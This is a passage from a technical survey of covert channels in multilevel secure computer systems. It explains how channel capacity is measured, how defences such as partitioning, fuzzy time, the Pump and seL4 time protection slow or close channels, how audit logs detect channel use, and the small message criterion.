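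*Time Protection* used this test on an operating system's defences. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) and *fence.t.s* (2024) later applied it to defences built into processors, comparing mutual information with a zero-leakage limit. *fence.t.s* tested OpenC910, a fast processor that executes instructions out of order. The result is in bits per observation, for the mix of secret values the testers chose. To get a capacity in bits per second, they would also have to find the mix that gives the highest result and divide that result by the time each observation takes.

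The other method is to build a working channel, send random data through it and count the errors. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) describes such a test on a cache that stores compressed data. The researchers sent 50,000 bits at each of many speed settings and reported the fastest setting with an error rate below 1 per cent. A standard attack, in which the receiver fills part of the cache and checks what the sender has displaced, reached 220 kilobits per second. An attack that exploited the time needed to decompress data reached 2,887 kilobits per second, so testing only the standard attack would have underestimated the leak by a factor of thirteen.

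Reporting only low-error settings can also understate capacity. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a channel between two graphics processors (GPUs) in the same server. The sender slows the receiver's memory accesses by transmitting bursts of data to the server's main memory. At 50 bits per second, 0.5 per cent of the bits were wrong. At 100 bits per second, the receiver had only about three measurements per bit, and the error rate rose to about 9 per cent.

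The faster setting can carry slightly more information, even though it looks much worse. If errors are independent and affect 0s and 1s equally, the capacity per bit sent is 1 − *H*, where *H* is the entropy of whether a bit is wrong. An attacker using a good error-correcting code could therefore send about 48 bits per second at the slower setting and 56 at the faster one.

Other channels are far faster. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) reports up to 16.14 megabits per second with 4.54 per cent errors. Three earlier processor channels reached 0.86 to 1.41 megabits per second. The sender changes how many of a variable's 256 bits are 1s, which affects how long a loop takes to run. The sender can transmit five bits at a time by using many different values.

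*Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) measured a channel between two programs sharing an Nvidia GPU. Programs read data through a unit that can handle only a few requests at once, so one program can signal by making the other wait. The rate rose with each GPU generation tested, from 20 megabits per second on the V100 to 44 on the H100. The H100's rate is 44 million times the 1 bit per second that the Orange Book described as acceptable in most environments.

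## Slowing channels: partitioning, delay, fuzzy time and the Pump

A developer who finds a channel too fast can remove it by redesigning part of the system, or slow it down. The capacity formula shows what there is to change:

*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *E*(*T*)

Moskowitz and Kang pointed out that a defender can make each symbol take longer, which raises the average time *E*(*T*). The defender can also add noise, which lowers the mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*). Most of these changes also slow the system for honest users, and Moskowitz and Kang warned designers against ending up with "a secure brick".

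### Partitioning by level or by time

Reserving part of a resource for each security level removes any channel that depends on using up the resource, as in the earlier example of reserved disk blocks. But if a system divides its memory this way, one level may run short while another's share is unused, and Gligor warned that this could degrade performance significantly.

Partitioning reduces performance much less when the resource is plentiful. UNIX System V, for example, lets processes communicate through message queues and similar objects, whose names come from a common set. Gligor noted that a developer could divide these names between levels without much loss of performance.

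A bus can't be divided this way, but levels can take turns using it. Gligor described a process dispatcher for multiprocessor computers that has two modes. In normal mode, it runs any waiting process on any free processor. In time-partitioned mode, it runs processes at the same time only if they have the same level. A High process can still congest the bus, but no Low process is running at that time to measure the delay.

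The amount of processor time lost depends on which processes are waiting. If they come in families whose members all run at one level, the processors stay busy. If every waiting process has a different level, all but one processor sit idle. Gligor suggested letting security administrators turn the mode on and off, and exempting trusted processes if the developer could show that they did not exploit the channels.

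### Delays on error returns

A delay barely affects performance if legitimate programs rarely encounter it. In a channel that works by exhausting a resource, Low usually receives one of the two symbols as an error message, such as the one for a full table. These errors are uncommon in normal use, so the developer can delay them without slowing successful requests.

The delay must be long because High can adapt by sending the slow symbol less often. Under Millen's equation, reducing the inode-table channel to 1 bit per second requires a delay of about 6.3 seconds on each failed attempt to open a file, roughly three times the delay given by the informal formula. An honest user who tries to open a file when the table is full would have to wait that long for the error.

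Deciding where in the code to put the delay can also be difficult. Gligor traced one UNIX variable, a flag in the inode, through nine paths in five operations. Placing the delay near the top level, in each operation, lets the developer choose the shortest sufficient delay for each. But code at that level can't always identify which channel a program is using. For example, the "creat" operation returns the same error whether the open-file table or the inode space is full.

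Functions deeper in the TCB serve many operations, so delays in a few of them can cover every path. For the inode flag, three functions were enough. But each delay must be long enough for the fastest operation that calls the function, so it slows the other operations more than necessary.

### Random identifiers and decoy processes

Delays work badly for channels that use everyday operations such as process creation, because delaying every new process would slow down the whole system. Most systems of the time numbered new processes consecutively, which let High signal to Low by creating a process. Low creates a process, High creates one to send a 1 or none to send a 0, and Low then creates another. Low reads a 1 if there is a gap between its two process numbers and a 0 if they are consecutive. Gligor put the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second.

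The remedy is to choose each new number at random from those not in use. Low can then learn almost nothing about High from the gap between its two numbers. With a good random choice, the channel's capacity and the system overhead are both negligible. The method is less effective when there are too few numbers to choose from. In that case, Gligor suggested also delaying the operations that let a process read its identifier.

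A system can also run decoy processes between High's and Low's turns on the processor, changing the channel's variable at random. They supply the interference that a developer can't count on from other users. But Gligor put the maximum reduction for typical channels at about 75 per cent, and even that would leave the inode-table channel with about 12 bits per second. The decoys also use processor time that legitimate programs could have had.

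### The price of noise in a replicated database

Moskowitz and Kang calculated how much noise reduces the channel's capacity in the replicated database described earlier, which votes on updates by *two-phase commit*. High accepts Low's update to send a 0 and refuses it to send a 1, but a refusal by any other user turns a 0 into a 1. If each of the *n* other users refuses with probability *p*, a 0 arrives correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the Z-channel formula gives the capacity.

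The system could add noise by refusing some updates itself, in effect raising *p*. To measure the harm to honest users, Moskowitz and Kang assumed that there was no Trojan horse and that all *n* + 2 users, including High and Low, refused with probability *p*. Low keeps trying until everyone agrees, and each attempt takes one tick. The average wait is

*E*(τ) = 1 / (1 − *p*)^(*n* + 2)

With 13 other users, the formulas give these results:

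| Chance that each user refuses | Capacity (bits per tick) | Low's average wait (ticks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 28 |
| 0.30 | 0.005 | 211 |

Cutting the channel to a third of its capacity roughly doubles the wait for an honest update. After that, the wait grows about in proportion to the reduction, so cutting capacity by another factor of ten makes updates take about ten times as long. A database that takes one second for each attempt would need nearly half a minute per update to get the channel down to 0.03 bits per second. Defenders therefore looked for noise that would hinder a Trojan horse more than an honest user.

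### Fuzzy time

One approach is to interfere with Low's clock. Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment introduced *fuzzy time* in 1991. Hu (1992) defined it as a collection of techniques that make every clock available to a process noisy. It is a compromise between real time and the purely virtual time that Lipner had suggested. Digital implemented it in the VAX security kernel, which ran several virtual machines at different levels on one VAX and was designed to meet the A1 requirements.

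The main target was a channel through the bus that connected the processors to memory. High floods the bus for a millisecond to send a 1, or stays off it to send a 0. Low constantly makes memory requests and detects when they slow down. This channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second, and the kernel couldn't supervise each memory request without slowing the machine badly.

Gray (1993), in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, explained how fuzzy time weakens the bus-contention channel. Low needs a clock to measure the speed of its requests, and it can make one from any regular event, such as a timer interrupt or the completion of a disk transfer. The kernel holds all these events until the next tick of a clock whose intervals vary at random, then delivers them together. It also rounds the system time that processes see to the nearest tenth of a second.

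In the VAX kernel, these ticks came every 20 milliseconds on average, so Low could read about 50 signals per second instead of 1,000. High could try to compensate by using more than two levels of bus traffic, but the information in a signal grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels. To carry 1,000 bits per second in 50 signals, High would need 20 bits per signal, which requires more than a million levels that Low could tell apart.

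Fuzzy time also disrupts synchronization. Each processor has its own random clock, so High can't detect when Low's measurement starts and ends. If High changes its signal during a measurement, the signal is blurred, so High has to hold each signal for longer than a tick, which should reduce the rate further.

Hu reported that the channel, which had run at over 1,000 bits per second, was reduced to less than 10. The slowdown was only 5 to 6 per cent of processor time on benchmarks with several programs running. However, 10 bits per second is still well above the guideline's figure of 1.

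Gray pointed out that the figure of 10 bits per second was not an upper bound. Hu and John Wray had explained in correspondence that Digital's team wrote a pair of programs to exploit the channel and measured how fast they sent data. The channel's capacity is therefore at least the measured rate, but a cleverer pair of programs might send data faster.

Nobody had calculated the true capacity, and Hu believed the problem was intractable. The effect of High's signal depends on how long ago Low's last tick came, so the analyst has to consider whole sequences of signals and find the best probability for each. At one signal per millisecond, even a tenth of a second allows 2^100 possible sequences. Gray's own attempts failed, but Gray considered the problem open rather than impossible.

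Trostle's *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (1993) suggested that the measurements might have been optimistic. Using the VAX kernel's average of 20 milliseconds between ticks, its model predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or about one bit per tick. Trostle proposed countermeasures, including a redesigned scheduler, that would close or reduce the channels in the model.

Fuzzy time had other drawbacks that the benchmark figure didn't capture. Every input or output request waits for a random tick on its way out, and the reply waits for another on its way back. Gray expected this to affect response times, especially in databases, but Hu's published results concentrated on throughput. A system that controls equipment in real time might not be able to use fuzzy time at all.

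The method also restricts legal communication. If High can read memory that Low writes, Low can use it to report each of its ticks, and High can synchronize with them. The kernel's designers therefore planned to add random delays to reads of shared memory, but the project was cancelled before they did so. They also had to accept a lower-quality random number generator to produce enough random data. If an attacker could predict the ticks, or work them out afterwards, much of the protection would be lost.

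### Gray's probabilistic partitioning

Gray wanted a method whose effect on capacity could be calculated. In *probabilistic partitioning*, all processors share an accurate clock that ticks every 10 milliseconds. At each tick, a random bit determines how they use the bus until the next tick. In insecure mode, they compete for it as usual. In secure mode, each gets a fixed turn, whether or not the others need theirs, so High can't affect Low's speed.

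Each interval is now independent of the last, which makes the capacity easy to compute. Gray assumed that High could produce 100 distinguishable levels of traffic. The capacity is a little under 700 bits per second if the bus is always in insecure mode, and is otherwise almost proportional to the share of time the bus spends in that mode. By setting that share, the designer can choose any capacity from this maximum down to zero.

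The bus still has to be in secure mode about 98.5 per cent of the time to bring the channel down to 10 bits per second. On a machine with four processors, one processor could then use only about 26 per cent of the bus, even if the other three were idle. Total throughput doesn't fall when all the processors are busy, but Gray acknowledged that some systems might need a much faster bus to compensate.

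Probabilistic partitioning also needs special hardware and protects only the bus, while fuzzy time is implemented in software and weakens every timing channel. Gray considered fuzzy time an excellent idea and suggested combining the two methods.

Interest in fuzzy time returned with cloud computing, where unrelated customers share processors. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen (Short Paper)*, applied it to Xen, a program for running virtual machines, to stop one customer's virtual machine from timing another's use of the cache. It had been unclear whether the approach would suit x86 processors, which provide a cycle counter.

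### The Pump

At the US Naval Research Laboratory, Kang and Moskowitz worked on the narrower problem of acknowledging messages that Low sends to High. A multilevel policy allows these messages, but Low also needs to know that they have arrived. If High sends acknowledgements, it can signal to Low by varying how long each one takes. If it sends none, Low may delete a message that High never received, or keep sending after High has crashed.

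*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a trusted device, the Pump, that sits between Low and High. The Pump stores Low's message in a buffer, acknowledges it to Low, and passes it on to High separately. It deletes the message once High has acknowledged it. While the buffer has room, Low's acknowledgement doesn't depend on High.

Two Trojan horses can get around the buffer if High stops accepting messages until it is full. Low's next acknowledgement then has to wait until High removes a message, which High can do after one unit of time to send a 0 or after two to send a 1. This is mathematically the same as the noiseless scheduling channel, so the capacity is 0.694 bits per unit of time with two delays and approaches 1 with many.

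One solution would be to limit acknowledgements to a rate that satisfies the Orange Book's guideline, but that would hold back honest traffic as well. Kang and Moskowitz instead made the Pump add a random delay to each acknowledgement, and tied the average delay to High's recent behaviour. The Pump keeps a moving average of the time High took to acknowledge its last *m* messages. It then sets

average added delay = High's moving average − fixed overhead − average wait for space in the buffer

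As a result, Low receives acknowledgements at about the same average speed as High accepts messages. If they came faster, the buffer would tend to fill up, which High could exploit. If they came more slowly, High would have to wait for messages. This barely slows honest users, because Low couldn't have kept sending faster than High could receive anyway. It slows Trojan horses much more, because each time High delays to send a signal, the moving average rises and the following acknowledgements slow down.

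The distribution of the random delay also matters. If the Pump picked delays evenly between zero and some maximum, High could wait longer than the maximum, and Low would recognize the signal with certainty. Kang and Moskowitz chose an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are less likely but there is no maximum. A real Pump needs a timeout, but it can be set far above the average delay.

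Kang and Moskowitz then considered how an attacker might respond. High could acknowledge *m* messages quickly to lower the average, pause long enough for Low to fill the buffer, and then send one symbol. If the fastest acknowledgement takes time θ, High can send at most one symbol every (2*m* + 1)θ this way. High could instead keep sending symbols after the pause, but the average would be high and each symbol would have to be slow or very noisy. They put the limit for this attack at 1/(*m*θ).

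For a buffer of *n* messages, a moving average over at least *n* messages, and a fixed overhead of *O* per acknowledgement, they concluded:

| | Upper bound on capacity |
|---|---|
| Buffer without random delays | 1/*O* |
| Buffer with random delays | 1/(*nO*) |

If the overhead is 10 milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the bound falls from 100 bits per second to 1, and the Pump does not deliberately slow an honest connection. For a site that needs a lower rate, the Pump can also lengthen its delays as the buffer fills, for example by doubling the average delay when the buffer is 80 per cent full.

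The bound of 1/(*m*θ) has not been proven for every attack. High could also signal by changing the moving average without filling the buffer, and Low could try to detect the change from its acknowledgement times. Kang and Moskowitz found a full analysis of this attack too complicated. They argued that a large change in the average takes High time and a small one is hard to detect, and they wrote that they "feel" the bound still holds. They planned to tighten it through further analysis and simulation.

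The 1993 analysis covers one sender and one receiver, which Kang and Moskowitz considered the worst case for the covert channel. The laboratory later extended the design to a Network Pump that serves many senders and receivers, and built a hardware version.

### Time protection in seL4

The Pump controls one connection, but programs that share a modern processor also affect each other through its caches and other internal memories. Having the programs take turns doesn't prevent this, because High leaves traces in the processor that Low can detect when its turn begins. Qian Ge and colleagues designed *Time Protection* to deal with these traces in the seL4 microkernel, whose proof had excluded timing. They thought denying attackers a clock was generally infeasible, so they tried to remove the timing differences an attacker could measure.

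Their approach combines flushing and partitioning. When the processor switches from one partition to another, the kernel flushes the small memories inside the processor core, resetting them so that they hold nothing useful to the next program. These include the level-1 (L1) caches, the record of recent address translations, and the branch predictor, which is used to predict what a program will do next. Flushing the large outer caches would take too long and wouldn't help when programs run on different cores at once, so the kernel divides those caches between partitions instead.

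It does this by *page colouring*. A page of memory can occupy only certain places in a cache, and pages that share the same places have the same "colour". The number of colours is the cache size divided by the product of the page size and the cache's associativity (the number of entries that can share one place). The level-2 cache on the x86 processor in the tests holds 256 kilobytes and is 8-way associative, so with 4-kilobyte pages it has 8 colours. If High and Low receive pages of different colours, they never displace each other's data. The same processor's level-1 caches have only one colour, so the kernel has to flush them.

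Programs with separate memory still shared the kernel, which left a channel between them. Ge and colleagues built a 395-bit-per-second channel in which High made different system calls and Low measured which parts of the cache the kernel had used. They closed it by giving each partition its own copy of almost the entire kernel, in memory of that partition's colours. The remaining estimate was 0.0006 bits per 2-millisecond observation, which they regarded as closed or negligible. If real, that leak would be about 0.3 bits per second.

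The flush can also leak information. The processor must write modified data back to memory before it clears the L1 data cache, so High can lengthen the switch by modifying more data. The kernel therefore makes every switch take the same fixed time, long enough for the slowest flush. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other partitions, since High could otherwise set a timer to interrupt Low's turn.

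Ge and colleagues tested channels through individual parts of an x86 processor and an Arm processor. In the x86 results below, an estimate higher than the value in the last column is evidence of a leak.

| Shared part | Unprotected (thousandths of a bit per observation) | With time protection | Highest value consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
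| Address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Level-2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

On the Arm processor, the tests found no remaining leak. The x86 processor still had a clear leak through the level-2 cache, even though High and Low used different colours. Ge and colleagues blamed the prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it and which the kernel doesn't control well enough to flush or divide. When they turned off the data prefetcher, the estimate fell to 6.4, still slightly above the corresponding limit of 4.1.

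The performance overhead was small. Switching partitions took about 30 microseconds on either processor, compared with 271 on x86 and 414 on Arm when the kernel flushed everything. Since a partition typically runs for at least 10 milliseconds, 30 microseconds is no more than 0.3 per cent of its time. When limited to half the cache colours, most benchmark programs slowed by less than 2 per cent on x86 and less than 1 per cent on Arm, though one cache-heavy program slowed by 6.5 per cent on Arm. Messages between programs also took about 14 per cent longer on Arm, because the processor handled several copies of the kernel less efficiently.

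Time protection does not close the bus channel that fuzzy time was meant to weaken. Intel processors can limit how much memory bandwidth each core uses, but only approximately, which isn't enough to stop a covert channel. Ge and colleagues therefore assumed that only one partition runs at a time across all the cores where confinement matters. This is essentially Gligor's time-partitioned mode, and it has the same drawback when the waiting programs belong to different partitions.

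### Hardware support by 2026

Some of the remaining leaks and delays came from missing processor instructions. The x86 processor had no usable way to flush only its L1 caches, so the kernel had to displace their contents by reading through a buffer and making a long series of jumps. This took about 25 microseconds, whereas a proper instruction should have taken less than 1 microsecond, and it relied on guesses about undocumented hardware. Sison (2026) also noted that none of the platforms in those early tests had hardware support for waiting until a fixed time.

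Researchers at ETH Zurich added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V processor. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* compared three versions. The first flushed the components already known to leak, and the second also flushed others that the researchers had identified by hand. Only the third, which erased all internal state that programs don't directly control, consistently closed every channel they tested. It slowed the system by 2.1 per cent at 1 gigahertz with a context switch every millisecond, and needed almost no extra hardware. Because the first two versions failed, the results suggest that adding flushes for one known channel at a time is unreliable.

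The rest of the chip needs similar treatment. Wistoff (2024) proposed dividing every shared hardware resource into units, assigning each unit to one partition at a time, and flushing it before another partition receives it. The operating system would have to know about every shared resource, including the connections between components, and how to divide each one. Trustworthy Systems has defined a contract between the processor and the operating system that sets out the general properties hardware must provide for this to work.

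This contract also gives researchers a basis for formal proofs. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out a formal model of time protection that could be connected to seL4's existing proof about storage channels. Sison and colleagues have since been working to extend the kernel's proofs to show that it enforces time protection if the hardware supplies the necessary operations. The seL4 Summit programme (2026) described this verification as still in progress in September 2026. By then the team had also built a way for time-protected partitions to communicate with each other on Cheshire, a RISC-V platform.

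## Auditing channels instead of closing them

If closing or slowing a channel would degrade performance too much, the developer can leave it open and have the system record its use. Gligor described this as deterrence. Any user can still exploit the channel, but the log should identify the sender and receiver, so anyone who uses it risks discovery.

Gligor noted that the Orange Book weakened this deterrent by requiring only the ability to audit, and only for storage channels. Administrators could therefore leave auditing off, in which case it would do little to deter an attacker.

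### What the log must contain

A log entry has to show which channel a program used, or at least which type, and which processes sent and received. Users must not be able to bypass the logging. The logging must also avoid false alarms, or administrators can't tell leaks from ordinary work.

Identifying the receiver is especially important in a Trojan horse attack, because the sending process usually belongs to an innocent user who ran the Trojan horse. The receiving process is more likely to lead to the program's author.

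In principle, a log is sufficient if it records a channel's variable and every operation that alters or views it. A complete entry therefore contains the process, its security level, the operation, the variable and the outcome.

Ordinary audit records identified the process and the object it used, such as a file, and gave the security levels of both, the type of event, and whether it succeeded. This was enough to show who opened which file, but the records had no field for a covert channel's variable, which may be the number of free entries in a table.

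An error message can sometimes supply the missing information. If a particular error occurs only when a certain table is full, the auditor who sees that error knows that the process has viewed the state of the table. A successful request is harder to interpret because the process may have altered the variable, viewed it, or done something unrelated to the channel. Gligor concluded that the system must record the variable whenever an operation associated with a channel succeeds.

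### When the same operation can be innocent or covert

Virgil Gligor and Shiuh-Pyng Shieh studied these problems on Secure Xenix. They found that an operation's name and outcome often aren't enough to tell whether a program has used a channel, because that also depends on the operation's arguments (the values the program supplies) and the system's state.

*Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) gives the example of "chsize", a call that changes a file's size. High can signal by shrinking a file, which frees disk blocks that Low can count, but not by enlarging one. An ordinary log would record both calls as a successful "chsize".

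With "creat", the auditor also needs to know whether the file already existed, since this determines whether the call frees disk space or uses an inode. The call names the file system whose free space changes.

The log may also fail to show which process is the sender. In the process-number channel, High sends and Low receives by creating processes, so both call "fork" and neither gets an error. The security levels help identify the sender, since only a flow from High to Low breaks the multilevel rules. But on a busy system, many processes at both levels call "fork" for ordinary reasons.

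### Disguising a message as noise

Some operations check several variables in turn, and an attacker can use this to mislead the auditor. For example, UNIX refuses to overwrite a program file while someone is running it. In Secure Xenix, "creat" makes this check before it looks for a free entry in the open-file table. If Low receives the full-table error, it also learns that nobody was running the program.

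Suppose the open-file table stays full while Low repeatedly tries to overwrite a program file that High can run:

| What High does | Error Low receives | What the auditor records | Bit Low reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program | File busy | A 1 on the file-busy channel | 1 |
| Does not run it | Table full | A 1 on the open-file-table channel | 0 |

An auditor who examines each channel separately sees only 1s on both. According to Gligor, constant strings of 0s or 1s are the only patterns an auditor can safely dismiss as noise, so the message looks harmless. Low reads the message from the order in which the two errors arrive.

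Sharing an operation can also make the leak faster. Shieh showed that an operation checking three variables in turn can have four distinguishable outcomes, so each call can carry two bits, twice the rate of a single channel.

These attacks may be easy to notice for other reasons, since a full table stops everyone from opening files. In Shieh's experiments, exhausting a resource often slowed the system so badly that the test program could not send anything within a second.

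### Shieh and Gligor's audit system

Shieh and Gligor (1996) designed an audit system that consists mainly of an improved mechanism for collecting records and a tool for analyzing them. The collection mechanism has to record the state of the channel's variable, which ordinary logs omit. The auditor also has to keep enough information to connect events on channels that share an operation.

Auditing a channel requires changes throughout the TCB. Gligor's guide for the National Computer Security Center recommended that audit code cover every path through which a program can alter or view the channel's variable. For the inode flag discussed earlier, that meant nine paths in five operations. Developers also had to identify any storage channels that the system couldn't audit and explain why.

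Recording more events takes processor time and storage. Administrators can reduce the load by choosing in advance which events to record, but they can't later examine events they left out. If the log fills up and there is no temporary storage for new records, the system has to stop, slow down or continue without a complete record. The log also needs as much protection as the most secret data on the system.

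Analyzing the log adds further overhead. Shieh and Gligor (1997) wrote in *On a Pattern-Oriented Model for Intrusion Detection* that real-time analysis was often impractical because it slowed the system substantially. Administrators would therefore often discover a leak only after it had happened.

### Estimating the rate of a leak

Once the auditor has reconstructed a sequence of bits from the log, Shieh's method estimates how much information it could carry. Suppose the log shows *n* bits sent over *T* seconds, of which *k* are 0s. The estimated probability that the next bit will be 0 is

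*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a bit with this probability, the estimated information rate is

*B* = *n* *H*(*p*) / *T*

Shieh proposed reporting the activity to the auditor if *B* is above 0.1 bits per second and otherwise treating it as noise. For example, 100 bits sent over 100 seconds give an estimated rate of 1 bit per second if half of them are 0s, but only 0.08 if all of them are 0s, which would be treated as noise.

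One auditing method applies the guideline's audit threshold to what a program has sent rather than to the channel's maximum capacity, so it can ignore a fast channel that nobody is using. But its formula uses only the proportion of 0s and 1s, not their order, so a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 gets the highest possible score even though it is completely predictable.

The method also assumes that interference from other processes usually looks less random than a message. That may not be true on a busy system, where a table can fill and empty unpredictably without anyone signalling. Conversely, if an auditor applied the formula separately to the two channels in the "creat" example, each constant string of 1s would soon look like noise, so the formula is useful only after the auditor has worked out which events belong together.

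### What the log cannot reveal

An auditor usually can't tell what leaked, even from a complete log. High can encrypt the data before sending it, so the auditor may recover every bit and still be unable to read the message. The auditor also can't tell encrypted data from random noise by inspecting the bits.

Administrators may therefore learn roughly how much information leaked, but not which information. To be safe, they would have to assume it came from the most valuable data the sending process could read.

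Many timing channels don't produce usable records. In the bus channel, the processor carries out High's memory requests without calling the operating system. The system would have to intercept each request to log it, and writing the log would create more memory traffic. Gligor considered auditing impractical for channels like this one because they operate at too low a level.

Auditing can also push attackers towards channels that are harder to audit. Gligor noted that an auditor is more likely to detect the use of a noiseless channel, such as the upgraded directory, than a noisy one. An attacker might therefore prefer a noisy channel based on process numbers, even though it is less reliable. A developer who audits the channels that are easiest to detect may still leave attackers a good alternative.

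### Detecting unusual behaviour

Another approach uses statistical methods to profile how a user or process typically behaves and flag departures from that profile. Shieh and Gligor explained that these methods can detect attacks nobody has anticipated, but adapt poorly when behaviour changes for legitimate reasons, such as a user starting to use a new application.

Their own 1997 method instead looks for known patterns in the log. It traces how data and privileges may have passed, directly or indirectly, between processes and files, and compares these flows with a set of rules. It also records which programs each process has run, so it can help detect a Trojan horse even if the log doesn't reveal the channel. For instance, a site could flag any High process that runs a program written by a Low user. But Loepere had pointed out that most programs probably come from people with comparatively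 low clearances, so this rule could flag a lot of ordinary work.

The pattern method can't detect attacks that its designers didn't anticipate, and it sometimes flags flows that could have happened but didn't. Shieh and Gligor therefore expected it to complement statistical methods, not replace them.

Statistical detection can also work for timing channels between computers. High can signal by varying the gaps between packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Recording when each packet passes a device on the network is much easier than recording every memory request inside a computer. In *Network Covert Channels*, Cabuk (2006) studied how to design, detect and eliminate network channels.

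A simple network channel divides time into equal slots. High sends a packet in a slot for a 1 and sends nothing for a 0. The gaps between packets are then multiples of the slot length, and a detector can look for this pattern.

High can make the channel less obvious by copying gaps from legitimate traffic, using one of the shorter gaps to send a 0 and one of the longer gaps to send a 1. An encrypted message contains about as many 0s as 1s, so if High encrypts the message, the mixture of gaps will look normal. The detector then has to examine the order of the gaps as well, since in real traffic the length of one gap often depends on those before it.

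Even a small error rate can make such a detector impractical. Suppose it recognizes 99 per cent of covert channels and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent connections. If one connection in 100,000 contains a covert channel, administrators will have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms for every real leak they find. A stricter test would reduce the false alarms but generally miss more leaks.

### When detection comes too late

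How much an attacker can steal before discovery depends on the channel's rate and how often administrators review the log. If they review it once a day, a channel of 1 bit per second can leak 86,400 bits between reviews, enough for 1,350 encryption keys of 64 bits each. Auditing is therefore most useful when the attacker needs much longer than the time between reviews to obtain anything valuable.

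In Gligor's example of a favourable case, a collection of 10,000 satellite images leaks through a channel of 10,000 bits per second. Each image contains about 2.1 million bits, so it takes about three and a half minutes to send. After an hour, the attacker has less than 0.2 per cent of the collection. Gligor thought a later review of the log would very likely reveal such a long leak. If administrators caught it after a day, the attacker would have about 4 per cent of the images.

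This reasoning assumes that no small group of images is especially valuable. If the attacker wants one particular image, the leak could be over in minutes, long before anyone reviews the log.

Encryption keys are harder to protect by auditing because a channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit key in less than 11 minutes. If the key stays in use for eight hours, as in Gligor's example, the attacker has most of that time to exploit it. A later review may well miss such a short leak, and Gligor thought that auditing during the leak was even less likely to catch it.

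Late detection is still useful if the owner can make the stolen information worthless. Replacing a key protects messages sent afterwards, but not messages the attacker has already intercepted and decrypted. An image can't be replaced this way, although catching the attacker may prevent the theft of other images.

*Integrated criteria for covert channel auditing* proposed also considering the difference in security level between the sender and receiver when choosing which channels to audit. Under such a rule, a leak from Top Secret to Unclassified could justify closer auditing than an equally fast leak from Top Secret to Secret.

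## Why a bit rate alone does not measure the danger

The developers who measured, slowed and audited covert channels mostly judged a channel's danger by its capacity. In *Covert Channels — Here to Stay?*, Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone isn't enough. Capacity describes the rate a channel approaches when High sends data indefinitely, so it suits an owner worried about very long files leaking over a long time. But many secrets are short, such as a password, an encryption key or the answer to a yes-or-no question.

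### A leak through a channel with zero capacity

Moskowitz and Kang demonstrated the problem with a noiseless channel that slows down each time High uses it. The first bit takes 1 tick, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and the *n*th takes 2^(*n* − 1). Sending *n* bits therefore takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n* − 1) = 2^*n* − 1 ticks

and the capacity is

*C* = lim *n* / (2^*n* − 1) = 0

as *n* grows without limit. Yet High can send any four-bit message through this channel in 15 ticks, without a single error. If a tick lasts one millisecond, longer messages take the following times:

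| Length of message | Time to send it | Average rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 15 milliseconds | 267 |
| 10 bits | 1 second | 9.8 |
| 20 bits | 17 minutes | 0.02 |
| 30 bits | 12 days | 0.00003 |
| 64 bits | about 580 million years | practically 0 |

An evaluator who looked only at capacity would consider this channel safer than any the Orange Book's guideline allows. That judgment is correct if the secret is a 64-bit key, but not if it is a ten-bit number.

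On a noisy channel, a short message can also be harder to send than the capacity suggests. Shannon showed that some code can transmit data at close to capacity with few errors, but that code may be complicated and too long for a short message. The very slow channel in Proctor and Neumann's example, described earlier, has a capacity of about one bit every 88 minutes, but that figure doesn't account for how sure the spy needs to be. To be 99 per cent sure of a one-bit answer, the spy needs about five hours.

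### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang proposed using a second measure alongside capacity, which they called the *small message criterion*. It has three parts:

- **Length:** how many bits the message contains.
- **Time:** how long the channel takes to deliver it. A ten-bit message that takes a week may not matter, even if the same message in one second would.
- **Accuracy:** what percentage of the message arrives correctly. Below some level, a garbled message may no longer be a threat.

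Designers would use the criterion to decide which combinations of message length, delivery time and accuracy a system may tolerate. To apply it, a site could start with the shortest message whose leak it could not accept, and decide how soon and how accurately an attacker would need to receive it. An evaluator would then work out whether any channel could deliver that message within those limits.

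Suppose a site wants to prevent an attacker from learning a yes-or-no answer with 99 per cent accuracy within two minutes. In the replicated database discussed earlier, High accepts Low's update to send a 0 and refuses it to send a 1. If each of 13 other users refuses one update in five, the capacity is 0.03 bits per attempt. At one attempt per second, that is below 0.1 bits per second, so an evaluator applying Gligor's two-limit policy would ignore the channel.

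High can still send the answer by repeating it. High refuses every update if the answer is 1 and accepts every update if it is 0, so Low knows the answer is 0 as soon as one succeeds. All 13 other users accept a given update about 5.5 per cent of the time, so if High accepts them all, 82 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. The channel therefore fails the site's test in less than a minute and a half, even with enough noise to make an honest user wait an average of 28 seconds for each update.

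Moskowitz and Kang did not apply the criterion to this database. They left all three values for others to choose, and planned to give designers trade-offs between security and performance in later work. They suggested that the values could change with the sensitivity of the data, so that a site could accept a tighter limit and a slower system for its most critical secrets. They thought the Pump, their device for sending messages from Low to High, did well by this criterion because its design makes it very difficult to leak even a tiny message quickly.

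### Satellite images and encryption keys

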